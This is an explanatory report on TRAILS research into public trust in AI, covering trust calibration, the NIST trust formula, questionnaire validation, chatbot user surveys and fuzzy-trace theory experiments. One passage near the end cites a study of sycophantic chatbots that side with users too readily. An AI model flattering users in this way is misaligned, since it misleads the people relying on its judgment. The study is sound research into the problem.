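# TRAILS research on public trust in AI: how trust is measured and when it is warranted

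## What TRAILS studies and what it means by trust

TRAILS, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society, is a US research institute that works on building, evaluating and governing AI systems that people have good reason to trust. Two federal agencies, the National Science Foundation and the measurement standards agency NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology), provided $20 million to start the institute in May 2023. The University of Maryland and George Washington University lead it, with Morgan State University and Cornell University as partners. More than 100 researchers now take part, according to GW Today's *Researchers at the Heart of AI Look to the Future* (2026). The institute also gives seed grants for new projects. The latest round, announced in August in GW Engineering's *TRAILS Awards Over $515K for Trustworthy AI Research* (2026), went to five teams.

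The research has four strands. Participatory design involves the people a system will affect in designing it. Methods and metrics covers new algorithms and ways to test them. Participatory governance covers how policymakers can foster trust and accountability. David Broniatowski, an engineering professor at George Washington and the institute's deputy director, leads the fourth strand, sense-making, which bears most directly on public trust. TRAILS says this strand evaluates how people make sense of AI systems, and how far the systems' reliability, fairness, transparency and accountability can lead to "appropriate levels of trust". Valerie Reyna, a Cornell psychologist, contributes expertise in human judgment, including fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people base decisions mostly on the bottom-line meaning of information.

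The word "appropriate" matters because people can trust AI too much or too little. In the University of Maryland's *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023), the institute's director, Hal Daumé III, warned that people "overtrust" AI systems to do things the systems cannot do and "undertrust" systems that could help them. The stated goal was that trust should match trustworthiness. But the same release also described technologies "designed to promote trust", and a later funding announcement from TRAILS (2025) described research that would, over time, increase trust in AI. These aims conflict when people already overtrust a system, because matching trust to trustworthiness would then mean reducing trust. Matching is the more defensible aim, and the sense-making strand adopts it.

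### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and calibration

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when a mistake would do harm. *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, a draft NIST report by Stanton and Jensen (2021), takes this idea from a model in organisational research by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who wrote of a "willingness to be vulnerable" to another party. Stanton and Jensen show why the stakes matter by contrasting a doctor using a diagnostic system in a critical-care unit with a student taking song suggestions on campus. The student has little to lose, so a bad suggestion hardly tests trust.

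Trustworthiness means the qualities of a system that would justify trusting it. *In AI We Trust* quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill's argument that trust is often misplaced, since people trust deceivers and refuse to trust others who deserve it. Users act on perceived trustworthiness, which is their own judgment of how trustworthy the system is. Muir, an early researcher on automation, pointed out that some people used automated banking machines and others did not, although the machines were the same for everyone, so the difference had to come from the people.

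Reliance is what a person does with a system's output, such as accepting or rejecting an answer. It may not indicate trust, since *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes earlier findings that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system. Surveys of chatbot users have the opposite limitation, because they mostly record what people say and rarely what they do.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the system can do, so that the user accepts its good output and rejects its bad output. This combines two requirements. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) cites a definition that requires only that perceived trustworthiness match actual trustworthiness. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) takes up a behavioural definition, which requires that people be able to "discriminate correct and incorrect AI advice" and act on the difference. A user can judge a system's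 trustworthiness accurately and still fail to do this.

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. User A accepts every answer. User B knows that the AI is right 80% of the time and accepts a random 80% of its answers. User C reads each answer and tries to judge whether it is right.

| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 80 | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 20 | 16 | 4 |
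| Total accepted | 100 | 80 | 76 |
| Over-reliance (share of wrong answers accepted) | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| Under-reliance (share of right answers rejected) | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| Right answers accepted plus wrong answers rejected | 80 | 68 | 88 |

Accepting 80% of the answers at random would, on average, produce B's figures: 64 of the 80 right answers and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. B accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, so B is not telling them apart, even though B's overall acceptance rate equals the AI's accuracy and makes B look like the best calibrated of the three. B even does worse than A, who makes no effort, because B rejects 16 right answers to catch 4 wrong ones. C's overall rate of 76% is further from the AI's accuracy, but C accepts 90% of the right answers and only 20% of the wrong ones. The useful measure of calibration is the difference between those two rates, which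 the overall rate doesn't show.

A user who agrees with the AI has not relied on it if they already had the same answer in mind. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) therefore looks only at cases where the user's first answer differed from the AI's, and counts how often the user then switched to a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) is stricter, and counts over-reliance only when the user gives up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. When an experiment did not record first answers, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates switching by comparing people who saw the advice with a control group who did not. These methods can produce different over-reliance rates, so results from different studies are not always comparable.

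### Four views of "trustworthy AI"

All of this assumes that trust can be scored, and not everyone at TRAILS's own universities would agree. Broniatowski, Joubin and six colleagues, including Aaronson, who leads the institute's governance strand, wrote *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), published in *AI and Ethics*. They start from the fact that governments have adopted "trustworthy AI" as a goal without agreeing on what it means. They attribute the lack of a shared definition to different worldviews, each with its own idea of what counts as knowledge, and deny that more careful drafting would supply one.

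They call trust a "boundary object". The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher of science James Griesemer introduced the term in 1989 for things that several communities share but use for different purposes. They studied a natural history museum, where amateur collectors and professional zoologists could work on the same specimens for different reasons. On this view, engineers, lawyers and activists can discuss "trustworthy AI" together even if each group means something different by it. Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues (2025) reach much the same position after comparing computer science, sociology, philosophy and law.

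*The epistemologies of trust* distinguishes four worldviews:

- **Technocratic:** trust is a matter of metrology, the science of measurement. The natural evidence would be error rates, benchmark scores and validated questionnaires.
- **Relational:** trust is a matter of agency and social contract. Joubin, the second author, holds that it is a dynamic between user and AI application and not a simple property of a machine, in the summary that the Elliott School's *The Epistemologies of Trust* (2026) gives of her view. Evidence would presumably come from how people and institutions treat one another over time, and from whether those affected took part in the decisions. Joubin also counts anthropomorphism, the habit of treating a machine as a person, among the risks.
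- **Critical:** trust stands against power. Someone with this view would ask who profits from a system, who bears its errors and who is able to refuse it.
- **Pragmatic:** trust is everyday verification. The test would be whether ordinary users can check an output with the means they have, and whether they do.

The evidence for this scheme is modest. It is a proposed way of sorting positions that grew out of discussions among institute leaders at one university, and it doesn't show how many people hold each position. There is also some evidence against it. *Trust Issues* (Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco, 2024) compared the vocabulary of trustworthy AI in policy and research documents and found broad agreement, enough to suggest that the remaining differences could be overcome. Both could be right, since people may use the same words and still disagree about what would satisfy them. But the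 comparison suggests that the disagreement is easier to find in arguments about evidence than in official texts.

### The NIST formula and its critics

Stanton and Jensen's draft is a particularly clear example of the technocratic view. NIST withdrew it in January 2023, so it matters now as history. It represents the trust T of a user u in a system s within a context a as a product:

T(u, s, a) = UTP(u) × PST(u, s, a)

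UTP, or user trust potential, covers the user's personality, culture, age, gender, technical competence and experience with AI. PST, or perceived system trustworthiness, is a user experience score multiplied by a perceived technical trustworthiness score. The technical score is the sum of contributions from nine characteristics: accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety, accountability and privacy. Each characteristic contributes its pertinence (how much the user thinks it matters in this context) multiplied by its sufficiency (how good its measured value is, divided by the perceived risk). The same accuracy figure contributes less in an intensive-care unit than in a music app because the perceived risk is higher.

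If two people both rate a system's trustworthiness at 0.8 but have trust potentials of 1 and 0.5, the formula gives trust of 0.8 and 0.4. Stanton and Jensen called the equation illustrative. They assumed for convenience that its parts were independent, and they left open how to rate risk and what scale to use for sufficiency.

In *Standard Evasions*, published in Real Life, Os Keyes objected that people are uneasy about systems that reduce the world to numbers, and that the formula reduces this unease to a number too. Stanton and Jensen's caveats weaken that objection, and they explicitly distinguished trust from trustworthiness. Keyes's stronger objection is that the formula covers one user, one system and one context, but leaves out the company behind the system and what that company wants. Keyes and two colleagues interviewed trans people about voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa,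 and found that they worried less about whether the assistants worked than about what Apple and Amazon wanted. Making an assistant more reliable does not ease that worry and may increase it.

The omission is striking because Stanton and Jensen started from a model that includes motives. In that model, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman said that people judge another party's ability, benevolence and integrity. The nine characteristics cover ability thoroughly, but none clearly corresponds to benevolence. Daumé came closer to it at the institute's 2026 conference, when he quoted a five-year-old who defined "trusted" as "is there to help me".

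Adding a term for the developer's motives would answer part of the objection, but not Keyes's further claim that trust is ultimately a political question of what work a system does and for whom. The four worldviews conflict over work-tracking software, another of Keyes's examples. On the technocratic view, accurate logs count in the software's favour. On the relational view, it matters more whether the employer consulted the workers. A pragmatist would want workers to be able to check the log against their own hours. A critic might object to the accuracy itself, because an accurate log makes it easier to fire people who fall behind.

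### Can a measurement still be wrong?

Broniatowski and colleagues conclude that a rigorous framework must be pluralistic and acknowledge the contradictions between these views. But if every worldview has its own evidence, a vendor with a poor trust score could dismiss any criticism as coming from a different worldview.

Some errors don't depend on worldview, such as an arithmetic mistake in the NIST draft's medical example. The doctor rates the pertinence of accuracy at 9 out of 10, and her nine ratings add up to 65. By the draft's own rule, accuracy should have a weight of 9/65, or about 0.14, but the draft prints 0.12.

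Other measurements are accurate but don't show what they might be cited to prove. User B did accept 80% of the answers, but that figure doesn't show that B can tell good answers from bad. Similarly, Keyes remarks that using a system hardly proves trust in it. Workers who cannot refuse a system will use it whether or not they trust it, so their trust can't be inferred from usage figures. Engineers have as much reason to accept this argument as critics of corporate power do.

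Pluralism cannot settle which question deserves an answer. An employer may show that the tracking software is accurate, and a worker may agree and still refuse to trust it, without either having measured anything badly. So pluralism seems compatible with calling measurements wrong, but only if whoever reports a measurement says what it is supposed to measure, so that others can judge it by that aim. Acknowledging contradictions does not by itself create this requirement.

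*Between map and maze*, a review of 82 papers on trust in healthcare AI, found that 66 of them left out the social and institutional setting in which trust arises. The review would keep metrics and checklists but stop treating them as sufficient signs of trustworthiness.

Broniatowski and Reyna hold one of the 2026 seed grants to test whether worldviews actually change how people respond to AI. According to TRAILS, they plan to use reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, to examine how people's values shape their views of risk and responsibility. They also want to know whether explanations that fit a person's worldview rebuild trust better than technical detail alone. Given the goal of matching trust to trustworthiness, the study would ideally also check whether the system deserved that renewed trust.

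## How trust in chatbots is measured

Researchers usually measure trust in chatbots with questionnaires. People rate how much they agree with statements such as "I believe that AI chatbots will act in my best interest", and researchers turn the ratings into a score. The score is useful only if the statements measure trust rather than something similar, such as enthusiasm for new technology. Jan Tolsdorf, a former postdoctoral researcher at George Washington University and TRAILS, has worked on this problem with Adam Aviv of George Washington, Michelle Mazurek of the University of Maryland, Mahmood Sharif of Tel Aviv University and three students. The team credits TRAILS with part of the funding for its first two papers. A $150,000 TRAILS seed grant supported the third, according to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the "Charisma Trap" in Human-AI Interaction*.

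### The shortage of validated questionnaires

Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *On a Scale of 1 to 5*, looked for validated questionnaires on how people see AI. They found 11 for AI literacy but few for anything else. Researchers studying trust mostly wrote their own questions or adapted older ones. Measures of fairness were worse. Of the 43 studies the team checked, 19 measured perceived fairness with a single question, and only one offered even a partial validation.

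Validating a questionnaire means gathering evidence that it measures what its name says. Researchers first define the concept and write statements that cover it. They then give the statements to a test sample and check whether answers that should go together do so. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which for k statements with an average correlation of r is roughly

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

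Alpha rises with the correlation between statements, but also with their number, so a long questionnaire can have a high alpha even if its statements are only loosely related.

A high alpha doesn't show that the statements measure one thing. To check that, researchers use factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many answers by a few hidden factors. It treats each answer as a weighted sum of the factors, with weights called loadings, plus an unexplained remainder. If two statements load 0.8 and 0.7 on the same factor and share nothing else, the model predicts a correlation of 0.56 (0.8 × 0.7) between them. Researchers use exploratory factor analysis to find the factors in the data, then confirmatory factor analysis to test whether the same structure fits answers from new people.

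Researchers also need to check that trust scores change when they should. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) set up such a check with videos of chatbots and automated vehicles. One chatbot answered simple questions correctly, and another claimed that 50 is bigger than 5000. A trust questionnaire that gave both chatbots similar scores would be measuring something other than trust.

Tolsdorf and colleagues piloted four questionnaires on 122 people in the United States and could not reproduce earlier researchers' validation of two of them. The team discarded the Artificial Intelligence Literacy Scale because 47 of the 66 pairs formed by its 12 statements correlated only weakly. The Human-Computer Trust Scale did better, but the team found three factors where its developers had found four, with no separate factor for competence. One of the two competence statements, about chatbots being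 "competent and effective", grouped with almost no other statements, while the other grouped with statements about depending on the chatbot.

A questionnaire is therefore validated for a particular use, and one validated for voice assistants may not be valid for chatbots. The team called for a shared effort to build better scales and to document failed validations, which researchers otherwise have little reason to publish. New scales have continued to appear. For example, *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) validated one for perceived bias in chatbots used for emotional support.

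### A survey of 123 chatbot users

The team used its instruments in a December 2024 survey. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2025) presented the results in *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents* at SOUPS, a conference on usable privacy and security. The 123 participants came from the online panel Prolific, and about 60% used chatbots several times a week.

Participants rated 11 trust statements adapted from the Human-Computer Trust Scale and ten fairness statements adapted from research on fairness at work. They also judged how likely a chatbot was to produce 13 kinds of harmful output, such as stereotypes, threats or false medical information. All answers ran from 1 to 5. Factor analysis produced eight scales: three for trust, two for fairness and three for risk.

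The survey and the pilot seem to have sampled largely the same people, so the survey probably doesn't confirm the pilot's findings independently. Both samples came from Prolific in the United States, their sizes differ by one person, and in both a competence statement loads at 0.63 on the same wrong factor.

The team used latent class analysis to look for types of user. This method groups people, whereas factor analysis groups questions. It assumes that the sample is a mixture of hidden groups, each with its own typical answers, and estimates each group's size and answer pattern, then the probability that each person belongs to it. The team settled on three groups, and 115 of the 123 people had a probability of at least 0.9 of belonging to one of them.

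| Average score (1 to 5) | Everyone (123) | Hesitant Skeptics (37) | Cautious Trusters (42) | Confident Adopters (44) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust: benevolence | 3.24 | 2.50 | 3.54 | 3.58 |
| Trust: low personal risk | 2.80 | 2.14 | 3.02 | 3.14 |
| Trust: reliability | 2.92 | 2.24 | 3.23 | 3.19 |
| Fairness: decisions and integrity | 3.40 | 2.68 | 3.71 | 3.71 |
| Fairness: politeness | 3.88 | 3.32 | 3.88 | 4.34 |
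| Risk: discrimination | 2.16 | 3.15 | 2.06 | 1.43 |
| Risk: unhelpful output and misinformation | 2.86 | 3.80 | 2.76 | 2.16 |
| Risk: offensive language | 1.69 | 2.29 | 1.89 | 1.00 |

On average, people neither trusted nor distrusted chatbots. They thought chatbots were unlikely to use offensive language and worried most about unhelpful or false output. The Cautious Trusters trusted chatbots about as much as the Confident Adopters did but expected more harmful output, so a single trust score would not distinguish the two groups.

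The number of groups is uncertain. The team had planned to rely mainly on the Bayesian information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises complexity, and it was best with five groups. A second test found no significant improvement from three groups to four (p = .20), but a significant one from four to five (p < .001). The team chose three partly because they were easier to interpret. All 44 Confident Adopters gave the lowest possible score for offensive language, so the separation between them and the Cautious Trusters may depend largely on that one scale.

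The scales also may not all measure different things. Fairness of decisions correlates more strongly with trust in benevolence (0.75) and trust in reliability (0.71) than the three trust scales do with one another (0.48 to 0.65). The wording may explain part of this. One fairness statement is about "accurate information", one trust statement is about whether users can trust the information they get, and one risk statement is about false information. Someone who thinks chatbots are often wrong would answer all three accordingly.

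By contrast, the politeness scale's low alpha, 0.64, is less worrying than it looks because the scale has only two statements. The formula for alpha implies that they correlate at about 0.47. That is not much below the average correlation of about 0.53 among the eight statements about decisions, which have an alpha of 0.90.

A more serious weakness is that the trust scores leave out both competence statements, so they cover ability only indirectly, through reliability. The survey does have a benevolence scale, which the NIST formula lacks. Because most of the survey's statements measure beliefs about the chatbot, the scores are closer to a measure of perceived trustworthiness than of willingness to depend on it.

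### Frequent use and trust

Frequent users trusted chatbots more. Among the Hesitant Skeptics, 41% used them more than once a week, compared with 62% of the Cautious Trusters and 75% of the Confident Adopters. After adjusting for age, income and other characteristics, the team found that frequent users had about three times the odds of being Confident Adopters (odds ratio 3.0, p = .014) and about a quarter of the odds of being Hesitant Skeptics (0.27, p = .004).

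Tolsdorf and colleagues see these results as partial support for the idea that trust grows with use. But the survey questioned everyone only once, and other explanations fit the same pattern. People who already trust chatbots may use them more. People who had bad experiences may have stopped, leaving the satisfied ones among the frequent users. A job that suits chatbots could raise both use and trust. Following the same people over months would show whether use or trust changed first, and randomly assigning some of them to use a chatbot more would be a stronger test.

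*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a survey of 115 UK students with four interviews, also linked frequent use to higher trust. It has the same limitation, so it makes the association more credible but does not show whether use leads to trust or trust leads to use. Its other results suggest that higher trust is not necessarily better informed. Students who said they understood how language models work trusted ChatGPT less, and the strongest correlate of overall trust was confidence in ChatGPT's references, which were known to be inaccurate.

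The team calculated that its small American sample could reliably detect only odds ratios above about 2.9 or below 0.35, so the study could easily have missed moderate differences. Small samples also tend to exaggerate the effects that do reach significance. The analysis tested eight characteristics in each of three models, or 24 associations, and about one of those would fall below p = .05 by chance alone. The largest odds ratio, 5.3, links being non-heterosexual to being a Hesitant Skeptic, but it is based on about 13 people in that group. It should be tested in a larger study before anyone tries to explain it.

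### When users look for faults

In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that people who tested a chatbot critically came away less sceptical of it. They asked 254 people in the United States to investigate whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair answers. Participants could chat freely through the team's tool and flag anything they objected to. They held 551 conversations, about two each, mostly on topics close to their everyday use, and often failed to find the faults they expected.

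Overall, participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy after the exercise than before it, whether or not they had found a fault. Participants who rated it higher at the start were less likely to flag problems. The University of Maryland account does not include the size of the increase in ratings, so its importance is unclear.

The team's explanation is that people treat a chatbot's answers as deliberate and reasoned, although a language model produces them probabilistically. People judge the chatbot by surface cues, especially its performance and apparent usefulness. The university's account also lists a professional tone, fast replies and the mere presence of citations. It suggests that many participants treated the session as their own audit of the chatbot and believed it had passed. Tolsdorf thinks lay users are particularly likely to miss subtle harms such as implicit bias. For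 example, a user might check that a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a bomb but not notice a stereotype in its career advice.

A simpler explanation is that the chatbot behaved well. People who expect bias and don't find it have some reason to think better of the system, but how much depends on how good their test was. Suppose a user thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be sound or biased, and that a sound chatbot never gives a biased answer. A skilled tester would expose a biased chatbot in 60% of conversations and an unskilled one in 5%. After two clean conversations, the skilled tester should be 86% confident that the chatbot is sound, but the unskilled tester only 53%. So even if the chatbot answered perfectly, an unskilled tester who mistook a weak test for a strong one could have come to trust it too much.

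The rise in ratings among people who did find faults seems harder to explain by the chatbot's good behaviour, and it gives the team's explanation some support. But these people may have expected worse. Someone who came looking for open racism and found one clumsy answer could reasonably raise their rating. Ratings might also rise after any pleasant session with a chatbot, whether or not people look for faults. Regression to the mean could explain part of the rise among people who started out very sceptical, since unusually low scores tend to be higher on a second measurement, but it would not raise the average of the whole group.

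An experiment could separate these explanations by giving some participants a chatbot with known faults and others a sound one, while a third group simply chatted. If ratings rose as much for the faulty chatbot as for the sound one, surface cues would be the likely cause. The study gives good evidence that lay users are poor at finding the faults they suspect. The evidence is weaker for the university's suggestion that users are gaining a false sense of security, because whether it is false depends on how trustworthy the chatbot was.

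The link between initial trust and flagging could arise because people who trust a chatbot search less hard for problematic answers, or because they see the same answers and excuse them. Either way, testing by users works least well for the people most likely to overtrust.

### When stated trust and behaviour part

People may change their ratings without changing what they do. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PaperTrail*, a study done outside TRAILS, at the University of Minnesota and NASA. Their interface breaks a chatbot's answer about scientific papers into separate claims, matches each to evidence in the papers, and shows which claims lack support and what the answer omits. They compared it with an interface that links the answer's sentences to source passages, much as commercial chatbots do.

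Twenty-six NASA researchers and engineers used both. In each of two tasks, they edited an AI-written draft of about 300 words and could question the chatbot as they worked. They then rated their trust in the language model from 1 to 7. To measure reliance, Martin-Boyle and colleagues compared the draft with the edited version:

reliance = 1 − (word edits / words in the longer version)

Word edits are the additions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, not counting common words such as "the". An unedited draft scores 1, and a draft of 150 counted words with 40 substitutions scores about 0.73.

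Average trust fell from 4.22 with the ordinary interface to 3.68 with PaperTrail (p = .015), a small to medium effect. Reliance did not differ significantly, at 0.73 with the ordinary interface and 0.75 with PaperTrail (p = .31). Among users of the ordinary interface, those who trusted the model more also edited less, with a correlation of 0.57, compared with only 0.06 for PaperTrail.

Time pressure is a plausible reason, since fixing a draft takes more effort than doubting it. The instructions suggested 20 minutes per task, the system was slow, and more than half the participants mentioned the lack of time. One said they depended on the AI more because of it.

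The result is limited evidence that behaviour did not change. With 26 people, the study could have missed a modest change in reliance. The measure also counts edits whether or not they improve the text. A researcher who corrects the one false figure in a draft scores close to 1, while another who rewrites accurate sentences for style scores much lower. One participant made no edits but questioned the chatbot to check its accuracy, which counts as complete reliance under the formula. So the study shows that stated trust can fall without a detectable change in editing. The formula can't be used to tell whether participants became better at rejecting wrong claims.

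*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found a related split with chatbots that side with the user too readily. Labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not its influence on them, which was measured partly by how far they felt they were in the right and whether they thought they should apologise. The split is therefore between two kinds of self-report, but it still shows that answers to a trust questionnaire can change when an intervention leaves the harm in place.

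### Calibration as a gap

None of the scores so far shows whether trust is warranted, because none compares trust with how well the system performs. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison. In the study, 418 people in the UK saw 15 images of skin lesions, each with an AI's melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the pixels that influenced the result. For each image, they rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy from 0 to 100. The calibration score is the distance between these ratings and the AI's measured performance. If average trust is 0.70 and the AI is right 80% of the time, the gap is 0.10.

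Each participant saw one of five introductions to the system. One showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's prediction. Compared with the introduction that gave the least information, this one affected calibration, but only in the ratings of individual images and not on every measure of performance. A general trust questionnaire showed no reliable effect once the analysis accounted for differences between participants. Calibration also did not improve over the 15 images, which is less surprising given that participants never learned which predictions were right.

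The set of images people saw explained about 31% of the variation in calibration for trust ratings, while the introductions explained about 3%. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that participants noticed how good the predictions were. But calibration here is the gap between a person's trust and the AI's accuracy, so differences in accuracy alone could produce much of the result. If everyone rated their trust at 0.70, and the AI were right 50% of the time in one set and 70% in another, the gaps would be 0.20 and 0. The set would then explain all the variation in calibration, even though nobody had noticed a difference. The trust ratings themselves are better evidence of whether participants noticed, and the set of images explained only about 6% of their variation.

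The gap also doesn't measure whether a user can tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, which is part of calibrated trust. User B couldn't do this but would have a gap of zero, because they knew the AI's accuracy. Comparing ratings of correct and incorrect predictions would show this.

For each image, participants rated how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy they found it and how accurate they thought it was. The three ratings correlated at 0.87 to 0.93, which means that people hardly distinguished between them. The distinctions remain useful to researchers, but using a separate slider for each doesn't seem to be enough to measure them separately.

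### Planned work on language and public testing

Julia Mendelsohn and Charlotte Vaughn of the University of Maryland received a 2026 TRAILS seed grant to analyse open-ended survey answers with computational linguistics. They will look for patterns in how people express confidence, uncertainty and concern about AI, and aim to build new measures of public trust across different communities. Open-ended answers could reveal concerns that a fixed list of statements omits. The new measures would need validation as much as any questionnaire does, because people in one community may say "I guess it's fine" out of real doubt and people in another out of politeness.

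In 2025, TRAILS funded projects to involve the public in red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail) and to support audits run by users. The probing experiment suggests that inviting people to look for faults will not be enough. They would probably also need guidance on what to try and a way to learn which faults they had missed.

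## How people interpret AI output

A trust rating records what a person concluded about a system, but not how they reached that conclusion. The sense-making strand uses fuzzy-trace theory, which Reyna developed with the psychologist Charles Brainerd, to explain how people get there. Broniatowski began applying the theory to AI before TRAILS existed, and worked with Lydia Gleaves, also of George Washington University, to test it in an experiment.

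### Fuzzy-trace theory

Suppose a tool reports that the most active 10% of accounts produced 52.37% of the shares of a news article. According to the theory, a reader remembers this as both a verbatim representation (the exact figure) and a gist (what the figure means to the reader, such as "suspiciously high"). *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* (Gleaves and Broniatowski, 2024) uses this example to show that a gist depends on background knowledge. The figure looks suspicious only to someone who knows that the busiest accounts usually produce a much smaller share.

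Both memories form at the same time, so a reader can remember a number without understanding its point, or the reverse. A gist is also more than a shorter version of the information. Rounding "52.37%" to "about 52%" makes the number easier to remember but no more meaningful.

People form several gists of the same information, some coarser than others. The coarsest are categories, such as "some" or "none". Rankings, such as "more" or "less", are finer, and exact numbers are finer still. The theory's main claim about decisions is that people prefer the coarsest representation that still distinguishes their options. They then judge which option is better by their values.

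In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for NIST, Broniatowski (2021) gives the example of a computer scientist comparing programs that detect malicious behaviour online. The task has two possible answers, equally common in the training data, so guessing would be right half the time. One program is right 52.4% of the time, which the scientist interprets as essentially no accuracy. Another is right only 26.7% of the time, but the scientist interprets this as some accuracy, because reversing all its answers would make it right 73.3% of the time. A novice who compared the numbers literally would prefer the first program. If several programs have some accuracy, the scientist has to ask which has the most.

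Fuzzy-trace theory treats intuition based on gist as the more advanced way of thinking, and experts as more likely to use it than novices. Many psychologists, following Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, instead treat quick intuitions as a source of error that reflection can correct. Broniatowski accepts that gist-based intuition can produce systematic bias when people lack the relevant knowledge. Reyna and Brainerd note in *Numeracy, gist, literal thinking and the value of nothing in decision making* that many people lack the practical mathematical skills to evaluate numerical information such as risks or survival rates.

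### Interpretability and explainability

Broniatowski's 2021 report also distinguishes interpretability, which is whether a user can understand what an output means, from explainability, which is whether a user can say how the system produced it. Computer scientists often treat these two requirements for AI as one. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation may be that the car's computer detected irregular fuel flow, while the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

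Different people need different information about the same output. If an algorithm recommends rejecting a rental applicant, the explanation might give the model's coefficients and the calculation that put the applicant below the cut-off, which an engineer could use to find a fault. The interpretation might be that the applicant is a risk because they have no rental history, which at least shows the applicant what to change.

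This usage is not standard. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls a model interpretable if engineers constrain its form so that it is useful to someone or follows what experts know about the subject. She uses "explainable" for an opaque model with a second model added to explain it. Her definitions mainly describe how engineers build the model, while Broniatowski's depend on who uses it.

Another of Broniatowski's examples shows a problem with giving people interpretations. A model estimates a 5–10% probability that a patient's infection is bacterial. He interprets this to mean that antibiotics have virtually no chance of helping, could cause side effects and could harm others by promoting resistance. But he adds that an expert might still prescribe them on the principle that it's better to be safe than sorry. The same estimate therefore supports two gists, "virtually no chance" and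 "a real possibility", which lead to opposite decisions. Whoever writes the interpretation chooses between them, and a user who sees only that interpretation may not realize another was possible.

### The Information Tracer experiment

Gleaves and Broniatowski tested whether supplying the gist improves people's judgment. In July and August 2021, 205 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged whether a web link was part of a coordinated misinformation campaign. They used Information Tracer, a tool that shows how a link spread across social media. The researchers excluded another 35 people who failed attention checks or did not complete the tutorial.

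The deputy director of TRAILS ran this experiment almost two years before the institute existed. Gleaves and Broniatowski credit TRAILS with supporting the preparation of the manuscript, along with NIST, the National Science Foundation, the Knight Foundation and DARPA, the US military's research agency.

Information Tracer provides three metrics for each link:

- **Breakout score:** how many social media platforms the link has spread to.
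- **Tweets per user:** how often the average account that shared the link on Twitter did so.
- **Concentration:** the share of tweets that came from the most active 10% of those accounts.

Everyone received a verbatim tutorial on how the tool calculates these metrics. A randomly chosen group also received a gist tutorial, headed "The Bottom Line", on what the metrics mean. For example, this group was told that a high breakout score is a possible sign of a campaign, because an article on more platforms can reach and manipulate more people, and that most links score 1 or lower.

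Each participant then judged one of three links, also assigned at random. All three led to articles containing COVID-19 misinformation. The tutorial had told participants that every link in the study was misinformation, so they only had to judge whether its spread was coordinated. They rated eight statements, such as "This URL shows evidence of coordinated posting", from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). The average ratings below are calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' regression.

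| | Not coordinated | Possibly coordinated | Definitely coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout score | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Tweets per user | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| Concentration | 11.11% | 16.78% | 19.51% |
| Average rating, verbatim tutorial only | −0.86 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Average rating, both tutorials | −1.43 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Difference | −0.57 | +0.43 | +0.44 |

The gist tutorial had no significant effect on ratings overall (F(1,199) = 0.35, p = .55), because it lowered ratings of the uncoordinated link and raised ratings of the other two. Its effect depended on the link (interaction F(2,199) = 3.74, p = .03). People rated the definitely coordinated link 1.02 points above the uncoordinated one after the verbatim tutorial alone, and 2.03 points above it after both tutorials. The gap between the possibly coordinated link and the uncoordinated one grew from 0.87 to 1.87 points.

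The interaction is small. It accounts for about 4% of the variation left over after the separate effects of link and tutorial (a partial eta squared of 0.04, compared with 0.24 for the link itself). No single link's rating changed significantly once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, so the results are evidence of wider gaps between links, not of a change in any one link's rating. People who had only the verbatim tutorial still rated both suspicious links significantly higher than the uncoordinated one, so Gleaves and Broniatowski go too far in suggesting that the metrics were "not very helpful" without the gist.

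### Numeracy and self-rated interpretability

Participants also rated the tool's interpretability, using statements such as "The system's results make sense to me". People who scored higher on a numeracy test, or were more confident in their mathematical ability, found the tool more interpretable. Those who found it more interpretable separated the links better, even after the analysis accounted for the gist tutorial. The tutorial did not significantly raise interpretability ratings (p = .11). Gleaves and Broniatowski conclude that there is more than one way to improve judgment, and that a gist tutorial can help people whatever their mathematical skill.

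The evidence for the interpretability result is weaker than for the tutorial result. The researchers ran the analysis after seeing the earlier results. They also did not randomly assign how interpretable the tool was to each person, so some other trait could explain both the ratings and the better judgment. The better judgment appeared mainly on the uncoordinated link, which people rated 0.27 points lower for each extra point of interpretability. They rated the definitely coordinated link only about 0.11 points higher and the possibly coordinated link 0.01 points higher.

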